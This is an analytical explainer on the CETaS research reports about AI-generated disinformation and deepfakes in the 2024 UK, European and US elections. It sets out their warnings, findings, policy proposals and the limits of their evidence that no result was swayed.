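# The CETaS studies of AI disinformation in the 2024 elections

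## What did CETaS warn of before the 2024 elections?

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a policy research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Its researchers published three reports on AI and elections in 2024. In May, five weeks before the UK general election, they warned of what might happen. In September and November they reviewed votes in the UK, France, the European Union and the United States, and found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed a result.

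The institute launched CETaS in June 2022 to inform British security policy, according to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). On the day of the launch, the centre released an analysis of the use of disinformation in the war between Russia and Ukraine. CETaS writes largely for officials, which helps explain why its May report included a long list of requests to regulators.

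Sam Stockwell, a research associate at the centre, led the work. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*, a notice for a talk he gave that summer, describes his field as the overlap of national security and the online world, especially radicalisation and violent extremism. His co-author Megan Hughes had come from the defence and security group at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, and Phil Swatton was a data scientist at the Turing Institute. The titles and months below come from *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, which Stockwell submitted to a parliamentary committee in January 2025.

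- *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election* (May 2024) is a briefing by Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton and Katie Bishop, the four authors named in That Tech Dive's *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections* (2024).
- *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections* (September 2024), by Stockwell alone, covers the British, French and European Parliament votes of that summer.
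- *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Safeguarding Future Elections* (November 2024) adds the US presidential election and a set of policy proposals, and its authors, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), are Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton, Zhang, Hall and Kieran.

### Why 2024 caused alarm

More people could vote in 2024 than in any previous year, though estimates of the number vary widely. In The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), Stockwell put it at about 4 billion eligible voters in more than 60 countries. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) gives 3.7 billion voters in 72 countries. The November CETaS report, quoted in Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (2024), gives more than 2 billion in at least 50. Part of the gap probably arises because some figures count everyone entitled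 to vote and others count only those who voted.

The 2024 elections coincided with the spread of generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video from a written prompt. Margetts (2024), in *The AI election that wasn't*, points out that countries were voting for the first time since the release of such tools, and that commentators labelled most of the year's contests, including the British one, "the AI election". People could now make a fake by typing a sentence of instructions, without the editing skill this once required. States with professional propaganda teams could produce more fakes, but amateurs could now produce them too. Stockwell thought this second change was at least as important, because it widened the range of people who might cause trouble.

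There were also real cases by then. Days before Slovakia's election in autumn 2023, an AI-made recording surfaced in which the leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler of the Munich Security Conference (2024) describe both cases. In Britain, fake audio clips of the Labour leader Keir Starmer had appeared on X in October 2023. Some reached 1.5 million views, and X refused to take them down, according to TechInformed. Another fake recording targeted the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, shortly before Remembrance weekend.

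In a Turing Institute survey that Margetts cites, about 6% of respondents recalled seeing a political deepfake, but over 90% were concerned about how deepfakes could affect trust and public opinion.

### Terms

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is false or misleading content spread without that intent, as when a voter passes on a fake clip she believes. An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort to change what a population believes or does, sometimes backed by a state. CETaS calls such activity AI-enabled if people use generative AI to make or spread the content, rather than older editing tools, ordinary bots or human effort alone. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, of something a person did not say or do.

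Astroturfing means using many fake accounts to make a view look more popular than it is. It is an old tactic that doesn't need generative AI, so a network of bots praising a party counts as AI-enabled only if AI also wrote the posts or ran the accounts. The later reports count viral cases, each of which is one piece or campaign of AI-enabled deceptive content that spread widely.

In its May briefing, CETaS was sceptical about AI content's effect on election results but worried about indirect harm. An effect on the result is a change in who won, or in vote shares, that would not have happened without the AI content. Indirect harm is damage short of that, such as abuse of a candidate or doubt about what is real.

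### Nineteen elections out of 112

CETaS published the briefing on 29 May 2024, according to *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024). Only a week earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called the election for 4 July. CETaS had started the project before the announcement and had been collecting cases from other countries.

CETaS counted 112 national elections and found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 of them, or 17%. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election* describes the 112 as elections "taking place since January 2023 or forthcoming in 2024", so some had not happened yet. TechInformed writes only of 19 out of 112 elections "since January 2023", which makes it sound as if all 112 had already been held.

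The 17% figure (19 of 112 elections) looks too low as an estimate of how often interference turned up in completed elections, because the 112 included elections that were still months away and had had little time to attract it. If 40 of the 112 were still to come at the end of May, for example, the share among the other 72 would be 19 in 72, about 26%. The true correction depends on how many elections were still to come and whether any of the 19 were among them. At least one probably was. In August, Stockwell wrote in The Strategist that the briefing had reported similar findings for "18 other elections" besides the British one, which suggests that the UK was the nineteenth, presumably because of clips like those of Starmer. Removing it from the 19 makes the illustrative figure 18 in 72, or 25%.

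The German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American think tank, keeps a tracker that counts only elections that have taken place, and its figure is much higher. According to GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, 39% of elections since autumn 2023 featured a significant deepfake campaign. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because GMF started its count later, when the tools were better, continued it past the end of May, and looked for deepfake campaigns, while CETaS looked for interference. But the briefing's figure of "fewer than one in five" depends heavily on which elections are counted.

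Undetected cases would raise the share further. GMF found that many deepfakes did not at first appear publicly online and spread through WhatsApp groups, where researchers have trouble seeing them. But a tally of elections does not measure the number of deepfakes in each. One crude clip can put a country on the list, and GMF's database has 36 deepfakes for the 2024 US elections and four for the British one.

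### Did any result change?

Stockwell and his co-authors looked for an effect on election results by comparing outcomes with expectations. If a candidate led in the polls but lost after a deepfake of them spread, that would suggest the deepfake had mattered. Stockwell and Babuta (2024), in *Ticking Time Bomb*, an article for a security magazine, report "limited evidence" that AI had kept a candidate from winning "compared with the expected result". TechInformed reports that the researchers compared results with polling data and found no clear evidence of a significant difference.

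"Limited evidence" and "no clear evidence" are slightly different claims, and Slovakia shows why CETaS might have hesitated between them. Progressive Slovakia suffered an upset loss days after the fake recording came out. Carr and Köhler call the recording's role uncertain, which seems right, because an unexpected result can have many causes and polls are off by a few points often enough to hide a small effect. When the Munich Security Conference pair concluded in October that there were no clear signs of AI having swung an election, they cited the CETaS briefing for the comparison with polls, so their conclusion is not an independent test.

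The briefing described "early signs" of indirect harms. Horton lists three: voters were unsure whether content was real, deepfakes had stirred up online hatred of politicians, putting their safety at risk, and some politicians were exploiting AI disinformation for advantage. A related tactic is to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Carr and Köhler give the example of an Indian candidate who said a clip of him criticising his own party was a deepfake, although independent fact-checkers found it authentic.

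### What might go wrong, and when

The authors sorted the dangers into three classes by target, which TechInformed sets out.

Campaign threats target how voters behave or what they think of candidates and issues, for example through a fake recording of a party leader abusing his staff. Information threats target the quality of the information available to voters and confidence in the outcome, for example through an invented news site full of AI-written articles. Infrastructure threats target the systems and people that keep an election secure. An attacker might use AI to write convincing phishing emails that trick election officials into giving up passwords, or might steal documents and publish them, a tactic known as "hack and leak".

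These classes can overlap. A false report that a polling station has closed is a campaign threat because it keeps people from voting, but it also confuses people about the facts of the election. Infrastructure threats are distinct because they can do damage even if no voter sees any AI content, so a count of viral deepfakes would miss them.

The briefing also contains a timeline, based on recent elections and academic literature, of when each danger was likely to appear and the estimated time to respond. As UKAuthority describes the timeline, people might use AI in the months, weeks and hours before the vote to damage a candidate's reputation, falsely claim that a candidate had withdrawn, shift opinion on an issue or make deceptive advertisements.

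CETaS expected disinformation during polling to shift towards confusing people about how, where and when to vote, through deepfakes, fake news articles and false polling information. British broadcasters must stop discussing election issues once the polls open, so a fake released that morning could circulate for hours before television or radio debunked it.

After the polls close, disinformation can still lead the loser's supporters to reject the count. CETaS thought the most likely fakes at this stage were announcements of a winner before the official result, along with deepfakes and bot posts alleging fraud. Stockwell later cited the briefing in his evidence to Parliament, warning that fake footage of people stuffing or dumping ballots could do most harm in a close race.

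### What CETaS asked for

Most of the requests went to Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and communications, and the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections. CETaS wanted them to draw up guidelines on AI in campaigning and to seek voluntary agreements in which each political party would say how it meant to use AI and clearly mark any election material made with it. It also asked both regulators to work with the Independent Press Standards Organisation, a press regulator, on guidance for journalists covering content that was AI-generated or alleged to be. It asked the Electoral Commission to include advice in its voter information on how to spot AI-based deception, such as false details about when and where to vote.

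Stockwell and Babuta also asked two government units, the Defending Democracy Task Force and the Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit, to run exercises with local election officials, media outlets and social media companies. The exercises would simulate deepfakes of candidates and attempts to keep people from voting. The task force was also to keep a live collection of AI-generated material from recent and coming elections, so that its staff could study trends.

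Voluntary agreements were about the most anyone could hope for, because Parliament had stopped sitting and could not pass a new law before July. Existing law was unclear. CETaS worried, for instance, that someone might use a chatbot such as ChatGPT to fabricate endorsements of a campaign. In later evidence, Stockwell noted that the Elections Act 2022 requires campaigners to put an imprint on online material, disclosing that it is election content, but does not require them to disclose that they have edited it digitally. He also doubted whether Ofcom and the Electoral Commission had the powers and resources to deal with a serious AI-based threat, which makes the May requests look more optimistic than they did at the time.

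In the announcement, Stockwell wanted regulators to act "before it's too late", while Alexander Babuta, then the director of CETaS, said "we shouldn't overplay the idea that our elections are no longer secure". These positions are compatible, since someone can doubt that a deepfake will change who governs and still want rules in place before candidates face harassment or voters give up on telling true from false. The case for acting quickly rested on those harms, for which CETaS claimed only early signs, and on how little time was left.

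According to TechInformed, examples of misuse were scarce, but mainstream media often amplified them and so inflated public anxiety. A warning to journalists five weeks before a vote can have the same effect, a difficulty CETaS recognised. It presented the paper at such an event, where Stockwell appeared alongside AI researchers from Oxford and Edinburgh, as Science Media Centre's *AI deepfakes and election misinformation* records. By January 2025 he was advising Parliament against "too much negative speculation on AI" because it could damage public confidence in election outcomes.

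## What did CETaS find after the votes?

In September 2024, CETaS reported 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election campaign, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The Turing Institute said in a news release that there was "no evidence" that AI-enabled misinformation had "meaningfully impacted" the results (quoted in Penketh, 2025, *BCS' Response to the Speaker's Conference*).

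The counts come from public reports and news articles. Stockwell writes in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that CETaS "closely monitored open-source literature" on the British campaign, and most of his sources for the misuse he describes are news stories from the BBC, Channel 4 News, The Independent and the Australian broadcaster ABC. So each of the 16 fakes spread widely and was then written about. The figure of 11 looks low beside the 16, given that the European Parliament vote took place in 27 countries, though a British centre probably finds British cases more easily.

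### Smears, sexual deepfakes and Russian pages

One of the British smears targeted Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman. A faked clip on X appeared to show him calling fellow Labour politician Diane Abbott a "silly woman". X recommended the clip, and several like it about other politicians, to one of the BBC's Undercover Voters. These were 24 fictional people for whom the BBC created private social media accounts to see what platforms show to different kinds of voter. According to the BBC's *Labour’s Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X*, the videos had tens of thousands of views.

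After the election, the BBC reported that the network behind the clip was a group of left-leaning activists who had also smeared other Labour politicians and some from Reform UK, a right-wing party. Some of their clips were plainly absurd, but others had candidates saying things that would have damaged them if real. Streeting said another politician had contacted him after at first believing the clip. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests the fake could fool people who follow politics closely.

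Other people used AI to make pornographic fakes of women in British politics, as Channel 4 News reported three days before the vote. According to Stockwell, many of the women said they felt distressed and "sick". Such clips can do harm even if nobody believes them, so a search for changed votes would miss it.

On Facebook, networks linked to the Russian government used xenophobic AI-generated images to push pro-Kremlin positions to British voters. Some images showed asylum seekers massing on the British coast, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*. Meta, Facebook's owner, took the material down, and Sunak issued a statement of concern. Polling day had arrived by the time the government reportedly set up an investigation.

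A second Russian effort, CopyCop, relied on text. Recorded Future, a security company, had first described it in May 2024 as a network of fake news outlets. Its operators used AI chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit the network's aims, then published the results as news. Stockwell wrote in The Strategist that the articles for British readers were about the war in Ukraine and were meant to reduce support for military aid. He tied the operation to Doppelganger, a larger disinformation network with Russian links.

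The operators often forgot to delete their instructions to the chatbot. In May 2026, Stockwell told MPs about one such article in which the leftover prompt, as he remembered it, was something like "Russia is good, Ukraine is bad" (Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In a similar campaign before the French snap election, the operators used AI to rewrite articles with a more "conservative stance". DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) cited evidence from the websites and Telegram suggesting that the campaign could be a new version of CopyCop.

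With such obvious signs of machine editing, many of the British articles attracted little engagement, but Russian media influencers spread some of them to tens of thousands of users. The articles' real source was often hidden so that readers would assume they came from a credible outlet, a tactic Stockwell calls "information laundering". Researchers can seldom be sure that a chatbot wrote a given article, so the forgotten prompts, which a more careful operator would have removed, were unusually good evidence.

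### Who made the fakes, and what mattered more

Despite the Russian activity, members of the public made most of the viral misleading AI content in the British election. Many said they meant it as satire or to "troll" people. That may be true, but people whose fakes have been exposed also have a reason to say so. Stockwell thought others may have wanted to help their party or may have lost patience with conventional campaigning.

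CETaS was worried about parodies because realistic ones can contain misleading claims about an election that some voters take as fact, according to Carter in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. Clearly labelling a parody as AI-generated helps. Climate campaigners did this with a deepfake parody of a televised debate, which they made to complain that nobody was asking about the environment. CETaS counted it among the beneficial uses of AI in the campaign, along with software that helped the fact-checking charity Full Fact decide which claims to check first. One candidate ran as "AI Steve", a chatbot that took questions from the public and produced policy proposals with the help of volunteers.

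In France, some of the AI content came from the parties themselves. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections* (2024) identified 51 instances of AI-generated images in party campaigning for the European and legislative elections. Three right-wing parties, Rassemblement National, Reconquête and Les Patriotes, regularly used such images without labels to promote hostility to the EU and to immigrants. An unlabelled campaign image can give viewers a false picture of events even when, unlike a forged speech, it doesn't claim that a particular person did anything.

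Older methods mattered more than any of this in Britain. Several investigations found accounts that looked like bots, some possibly linked to Russia, stirring up division over issues such as immigration. Most were astroturfing, posting thousands of fake comments in support of a party or policy, and a few circulated AI-generated material. According to Times Higher Education, the campaign group Global Witness confirmed that automated accounts on X were spreading divisive disinformation about climate change and migration, in posts with 150 million views. That is more than a thousand times the tens of thousands of views that the BBC reported for the videos in the Streeting case. The comparison is rough, because the larger figure adds up many posts and one person can account for many views, but it suggests that deepfakes were not the main problem.

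Stockwell similarly blamed the campaign's most prominent disinformation problems on long-standing features of social media, including influencer accounts and the algorithms that recommend posts.

### The US election

In its November report, CETaS described the volume of viral AI disinformation in the American campaign as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" compared with elections earlier in the year. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, lists six types of case in its summary of the report.

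Smears were the most common type of AI disinformation. In one video, Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, seemed to make derogatory remarks about Donald Trump. Other fabrications showed celebrities endorsing a candidate, such as Taylor Swift and Martin Luther King, who died in 1968, endorsing Trump. These fake endorsements seem to have come mainly from Americans, as do most of the parodies that other people shared as real.

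Foreign states had a larger part in two other types. Networks affiliated with Russia and Iran set up fake American news sources, sometimes with an actor as presenter and sometimes with an AI-generated face and voice. Bots also posed as American voters, and most showed signs of foreign interference. Russian-linked bots spread misinformation about the war in Ukraine, while Chinese-linked bots amplified conspiracy theories about the attempts to assassinate Trump. The Chinese-linked campaigns also ran polls on election issues, which let them collect demographic information about respondents. CETaS thought they could use this information to target voters better in future.

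In the remaining type, people said that real events were AI-generated. When President Biden announced on television that he was withdrawing from the race, some users claimed the address was fake and pointed to his supposedly unnatural skin colour.

CETaS also saw early signs of more automated campaigns. In one case, the operators used an AI-enhanced software package to create many fake profiles on X. The profiles could write posts and like, repost and comment on one another's. Fakes also targeted candidates well below the presidential race, including local ones. Forgers in earlier elections would have had little reason to spend time on a local candidate, but they have more reason now that a fake costs almost nothing to make.

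### Three deepfakes under the microscope

CETaS commissioned an analysis of how three of the best-known American deepfakes spread. They included a parody video of Harris and a fake that showed Secret Service agents smiling during an attempt on Trump's life, as if they were part of a "Deep State" plot against him.

Bots contributed little to the success of the Harris parody. The ten most influential users who shared it were all prominent Americans with right-leaning views. All had shared misleading content before, and none showed signs of being a bot. The video peaked after it was reshared by Elon Musk, the owner of X, who had already publicly backed Trump. Musk left out the maker's parody label, so people who saw his post had less reason to think the video was a joke than those who saw the original.

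The Secret Service fake spread differently, with three American news providers and a fact-checking organisation among its ten most influential amplifiers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that deepfakes often peaked after mainstream media had picked them up. The journalists clearly said that the material was fake. The firm treats this as a case of unintended consequences, in which debunking a fake spreads it further.

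That reading is plausible, but a fake can get more attention without deceiving more people. Someone who first saw the picture of the smiling agents in a fact-check also saw that it was fake. The coverage would do harm if people forgot the correction but remembered the picture, or shared the picture without the correction. A curve of total shares doesn't show whether this happened or the debunking worked. The Harris video is more worrying than the picture because the post that boosted it most removed a warning.

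CETaS cautioned that going viral is different from changing an election. It tracked how the fakes spread and who spread them, which doesn't show whether they changed anyone's vote. In a survey, 48% of American respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, but this doesn't establish that deepfakes changed votes either. A committed Trump supporter whom the Harris video made more determined could honestly report being influenced and still vote as planned. People are also poor judges of what has persuaded them.

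### Two explanations for the lack of effect

Stockwell told Parliament that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected election results across 2024, and gave two reasons. The volume of misleading AI content was low compared with other kinds, such as false statements by influencers and politicians. People who consumed deepfakes also often already agreed with them, so the fakes hardened partisan divisions instead of winning over undecided voters.

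The first reason has support from outside CETaS. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University, who studies digital communications and elections, told Tech Brew for *What happened to the AI election* (2024) that AI had been a "red herring" in the American race, a small part of a much larger body of misinformation. In his 2026 evidence to MPs, Stockwell said that voters see so much material over a campaign lasting weeks or months that a single deepfake would probably not change their minds, though he thought repeated exposure might have more effect.

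The best evidence for the second reason is the Harris parody, which right-leaning users amplified. CETaS thought disinformation of this sort probably consolidated existing beliefs, "including discriminatory views of women". But the analysis identified the video's most influential sharers, and their followers may have been more mixed. The Streeting clip fits less well. Left-leaning activists were attacking a Labour politician, and their audience on X presumably included people choosing between Labour and a party further to the left, whom a smear might sway.

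The two explanations also have different implications for later elections. If low volume protected the results in 2024, that protection will weaken as fakes multiply, whereas an increase would matter less if the audience's existing loyalties protected them. The American campaign had far more viral cases than the earlier ones and CETaS still found no measurable effect, which slightly favours the second explanation. But the number of American cases was still only moderate, so the first explanation remains possible.

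### Harms short of a changed result

CETaS was more worried about what AI content did to voters' trust and to the people it depicted. During the British campaign, users wrote in comment sections that they no longer knew how to tell whether a political clip was a deepfake. Some remained unsure even after others had debunked a clip, because it looked so real. These comments show that some users were confused, but not how common the confusion was or whether it lasted beyond the campaign. CETaS's statements about an erosion of trust are therefore better read as concern about a trend than as a measurement of one.

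The confusion also affected authentic material. Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate, had a profile picture that looked AI-edited. False rumours spread that he was not a real candidate, and he received online abuse and had to tell The Independent that he was not AI. People had heard a great deal about AI fakes and thought they had found one, but nobody had made a deepfake of him or tried to escape blame by passing off a genuine recording as fake.

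Stockwell attributed this to "persistent overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI threats to elections, which he thought had helped conspiracy theories to thrive. Babuta went further, saying in *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) that malicious content and the fear of interference "can be equally damaging to democracy". If they are right, people talking about AI caused some of the harm that CETaS attributes to AI.

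The fakes harmed the politicians in them more directly. CETaS saw spikes in online harassment of these politicians, and Stockwell told MPs in 2026 that some deepfakes had led to violent comments about the MPs they targeted. The 2024 fakes also distressed the women in them, and Stockwell feared that sexual deepfakes would discourage women from standing for office. In his written evidence, he says only that this "may" happen if more cases emerge.

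### The policy framework

The November report sorts its proposals into four areas, by the stage at which they would act. "Curtailing generation" means making disinformation harder or riskier to produce. CETaS proposed reviewing defamation, privacy and electoral law, and adding provenance records, which are embedded data showing where a file came from, to content the government publishes. In his evidence to Parliament, Stockwell wanted similar records in digitally edited campaign adverts. "Constraining dissemination" means slowing the spread of disinformation. The government would coordinate common tests for software that detects deepfakes, and Ofcom would write a code of conduct on disinformation. "Counteracting engagement" deals with how people encounter false content. CETaS wanted the press regulator to revise its guidance for journalists on viral disinformation. Gilbert + Tobin gives the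 example of leaving out links to the harmful material, advice that would have applied directly to coverage of the Secret Service fake. "Empowering society" includes compulsory lessons in primary and secondary schools on deepfakes and how to verify content. It also includes a legal duty on social media platforms to give trusted researchers data on harmful disinformation campaigns, which Stockwell described as an urgent need.

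## Can these studies show that AI did not sway an election?

The claim that AI didn't sway an election can mean three different things. It can mean that researchers found no evidence of a measurable effect, which can be true even if they had no good way of measuring one. It can mean that any effect was small, but researchers can know that only if their method would have detected a large one. Or it can mean that AI content had no effect at all. No study of a real election could establish that, because a few changed votes among millions can't be detected.

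CETaS claimed only that it found no evidence of a measurable effect. Its November report, as quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, refers to "no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered an election result" in places from the UK to Taiwan. Stockwell's wording for Parliament, "no conclusive evidence", is more cautious still. The Turing Institute also said it was difficult to know AI's true impact on recent elections, according to UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024).

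Some coverage claimed more than CETaS found. Vice's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024) has the subheading "AI Deepfakes Didn't Sway the 2024 Election". The headline of IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) is accurate, but the opening sentence turns this lack of evidence into a claim that the fakes "did not meaningfully impact election results". Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Barely Impacted 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good, Research Finds* (2024) attributes the small impact to poor quality, which was not CETaS's explanation. Stockwell thought the fakes were few and reached people who already agreed with them, and he worried that they were realistic enough to confuse voters.

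The journalists had some excuse, because Stockwell wrote in his January 2025 article that "we should be reassured" by the lack of evidence. The lack of evidence is reassuring only if CETaS would probably have noticed a real effect.

### What a count of viral cases misses

*Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference*, from CREST, a British centre for the study of security threats, distinguishes between effort, exposure and effect. It refers to "estimating" effects rather than "measuring" them because the data are so poor. A count of viral cases gives some idea of the effort that went into deception and a rough idea of exposure, but no information about effect.

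The count is also incomplete. CETaS relied on public reports, and reporters can't see most private messages. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that a growing number of people get their news from encrypted platforms such as WhatsApp and Telegram. AI-written text can also go uncounted because it is hard to recognise. Researchers identified the CopyCop articles partly because the operators had left their prompts in. Conversations with chatbots never go viral, yet King's College London's *Weaponising AI* reports that a brief one can shift a voter's preferences.

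Local races may be the most serious omission. Stockwell told Parliament that voters may be more open-minded about candidates in smaller contests, and that fewer fact-checkers and security officials watch them. He concluded that false content was more likely to affect the result there. A count based on news reports is therefore least likely to find fakes in the races where they have the best chance of working.

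Even so, journalists are very unlikely to have missed a public fake that reached tens of millions of people. The count is therefore fairly good evidence against one enormous deception, but much weaker evidence against thousands of small ones.

CETaS also had very little time to assess the American election. It published its report on 13 November 2024, eight days after the vote. The Brennan Center points out that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 presidential race became apparent only years later.

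### Sharers are not viewers

CETaS tracked three American deepfakes and found that the leading sharers of the Harris parody all leaned right. This is some evidence about the video's audience, but people who share political videos are unusually committed, and most viewers leave no public sign of what they thought. The analysis would miss an undecided voter who watched the video, came to dislike Harris a little more and said nothing.

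Comments represent the wider audience slightly better. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to sort the comments under posts of American election deepfakes by party. One analysis compared comments made around Harris's acceptance of the nomination with those from the rest of the period, and 58% of the latter were neither for nor against either party. This suggests that the audience was not entirely partisan, though plenty of partisans write comments that don't mention a party, and commenters are also a minority of the audience.

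### What polls can and cannot detect

The May briefing compared actual results with those expected from polls, but polls are often wrong by more than a deepfake could plausibly shift the vote.

In the British election, for example, the final polls put Labour on an average of about 39% and the Conservatives on about 22%, a lead of 17 points. In Great Britain, the area the polls cover, Labour won about 35% and the Conservatives about 24%, a lead of roughly 10 points. The polls therefore overstated Labour's share by four points, or more than a million votes, and its lead by seven points.

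If a clip like the one of Wes Streeting had reached 50,000 British voters, and every one of them had abandoned Labour because of it, Labour would have lost less than 0.2 percentage points of the vote. That is about a twentieth of the polling error, so comparing the result with the polls could not have revealed the clip's effect.

A fake seen by 50,000 people would hardly have mattered nationally, but Britain elects its MPs in 650 constituencies. Streeting kept his seat, Ilford North, by 528 votes. If the viewers had been spread evenly across the country, only about 77 would have lived there, too few to unseat him. A fake passed around local WhatsApp groups could have reached many more of his constituents, and no national poll would have detected its effect.

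Polls have a second weakness that better samples would not fix. If a fake changes people's minds three weeks before the vote, later polls include the change, and so does the "expected result" based on them. Comparing that expectation with the actual result can detect only changes that happen after the last interviews. The comparison is most useful for a last-minute fake with a huge effect, since a sudden ten-point swing would be hard to miss.

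In a close American state, a much smaller swing would be enough to change the result. Trump won Michigan by about 80,000 votes out of 5.7 million, or 1.4 points. Fox Business' *Nearly 50% of voters said deepfakes had some influence on election decision* (2024) reports a survey in which nearly 71% of people in Michigan said they had seen political deepfakes. In the Turing Institute's British survey, only about 6% recalled seeing one. The table multiplies each exposure figure by an assumed rate of persuasion. A voter who switches from Harris to Trump changes the margin by two votes.

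*Illustration only: the persuasion rates are invented, and the lower exposure figure is from Britain.*

| Voters exposed | Net share of them who switch to Trump | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 71% | 1% | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 6% | 1% | 3,400 | 6,800 |
| 6% | 12% | 41,000 | 82,000 |

With the higher exposure figure, the fakes could have decided the state by winning over a net 1% of viewers. State polls could not have detected a shift that small, because they often miss by several points. With the lower figure, the fakes would have had to win over about one viewer in eight. These are net rates, so the effect of fakes that helped Harris would offset some of the effect of those that helped Trump.

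### How persuadable are voters?

Research on political persuasion suggests that even 1% is high. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews this research and argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. It cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

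Stockwell has suggested that repeated exposure might have more effect than a single deepfake. As a partial answer, Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite a study of false statements by Trump, in which repetition made Republicans believe the statements more and Democrats believe them less.

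This is the best reason to think that the fakes of 2024 had little effect on national results, and it doesn't depend on finding them all. Its main weakness is that most of the experiments tested advertising. An ad is an open attempt to win a vote, so viewers discount it, whereas a deepfake can seem to give them a new fact about a candidate. Simon and Altay reply that the source of a claim matters more than its technical quality, and that AI can do little to make a source more trustworthy. Their argument is persuasive for an anonymous account on X, but less so for a cloned voice, which people may believe because they already trust the speaker.

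An average effect of zero in general elections also does not rule out effects elsewhere. The notes on the 2024 elections in CREST's *Disinformation* describe direct exposure to influence operations in the US as tiny, but allow for small short-term effects on less prominent issues. In an experiment, Amacher (2026) showed participants short videos without warning them that some might be AI-altered, and found that deepfakes influenced the opinions of potential voters. He measured opinions after showing people a video, so the result shows that deepfakes can persuade people who watch them, but not that the effect lasts through a long campaign full of competing messages.

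### The survey in which 48% felt influenced

The 48% figure for Americans who felt influenced by deepfakes also appears in a survey by McAfee (2024), a security company that sells a deepfake detector. In that survey, it is 48% of only those respondents who had seen a deepfake in the previous 60 days. They made up 63% of the sample, so about 30% of all respondents reported being influenced.

Even 30% is far too high as an estimate of changed votes. Simon and Altay explain that studies that ask people how persuasive they found a message report much larger effects than studies that measure changes in attitude, partly because people rate messages they already agree with more highly. Also, if just a tenth of that 30% had switched their votes in the same direction, the national margin would have moved by six points, and the polls would probably have shown it. The survey is better evidence that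 Americans thought they were seeing many deepfakes, though some may have been wrong about that too.

### Too few fakes, or too few found?

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters.

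Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or by taking real footage out of context, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the American election.

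CETaS barely addressed whether forgers would have made similar fakes without AI, and the cost estimates bear on that question. AI sways an election only if the result would have been different without it. If a forger would otherwise have hired an impersonator, then even thousands of votes changed by the fake would not be an effect of AI. But a few hundred dollars, though trivial for a campaign, is an obstacle for a bored teenager, and members of the public made most of the viral fakes in Britain. The argument that forgers could have managed without AI also weakens as the number of fakes grows, because the total cost of making them by hand grows too.

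Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 78 is a surprisingly small number and that the database may be missing many entries. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) of New York University think this possibility should stop people from drawing conclusions in either direction. They call declaring that AI was harmless "similarly impetuous" to predicting catastrophe. One slogan they object to, that political misinformation "is not an AI problem", comes from the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay.

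The researchers tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI use in American political communication, including local races, and ended up with 71 examples. They asked political consultants for their own material but received very little, perhaps because voters dislike AI in campaigns. Research assistants then searched Meta's and Google's advertising archives by hand for a small grey label reading "digitally created". They couldn't search by computer because the downloaded ad data left out that label.

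The NYU team is right that 71 examples are very weak evidence of how much AI content there was. This undermines any argument based on low numbers, including the first of Stockwell's two explanations for the lack of effect. It weakens the research on persuasion less, because how hard voters are to persuade does not depend on how many fakes the archives have missed.

### The 2026 dataset

Postiglione and colleagues have since put together a larger collection for the US election, with 231 deepfakes from May to December 2024. They started with 414 items from an existing database, fact-checkers and news alerts, then removed those that were no longer online, fell outside the period or did not come from a major social media platform. Images make up 169 of the 231.

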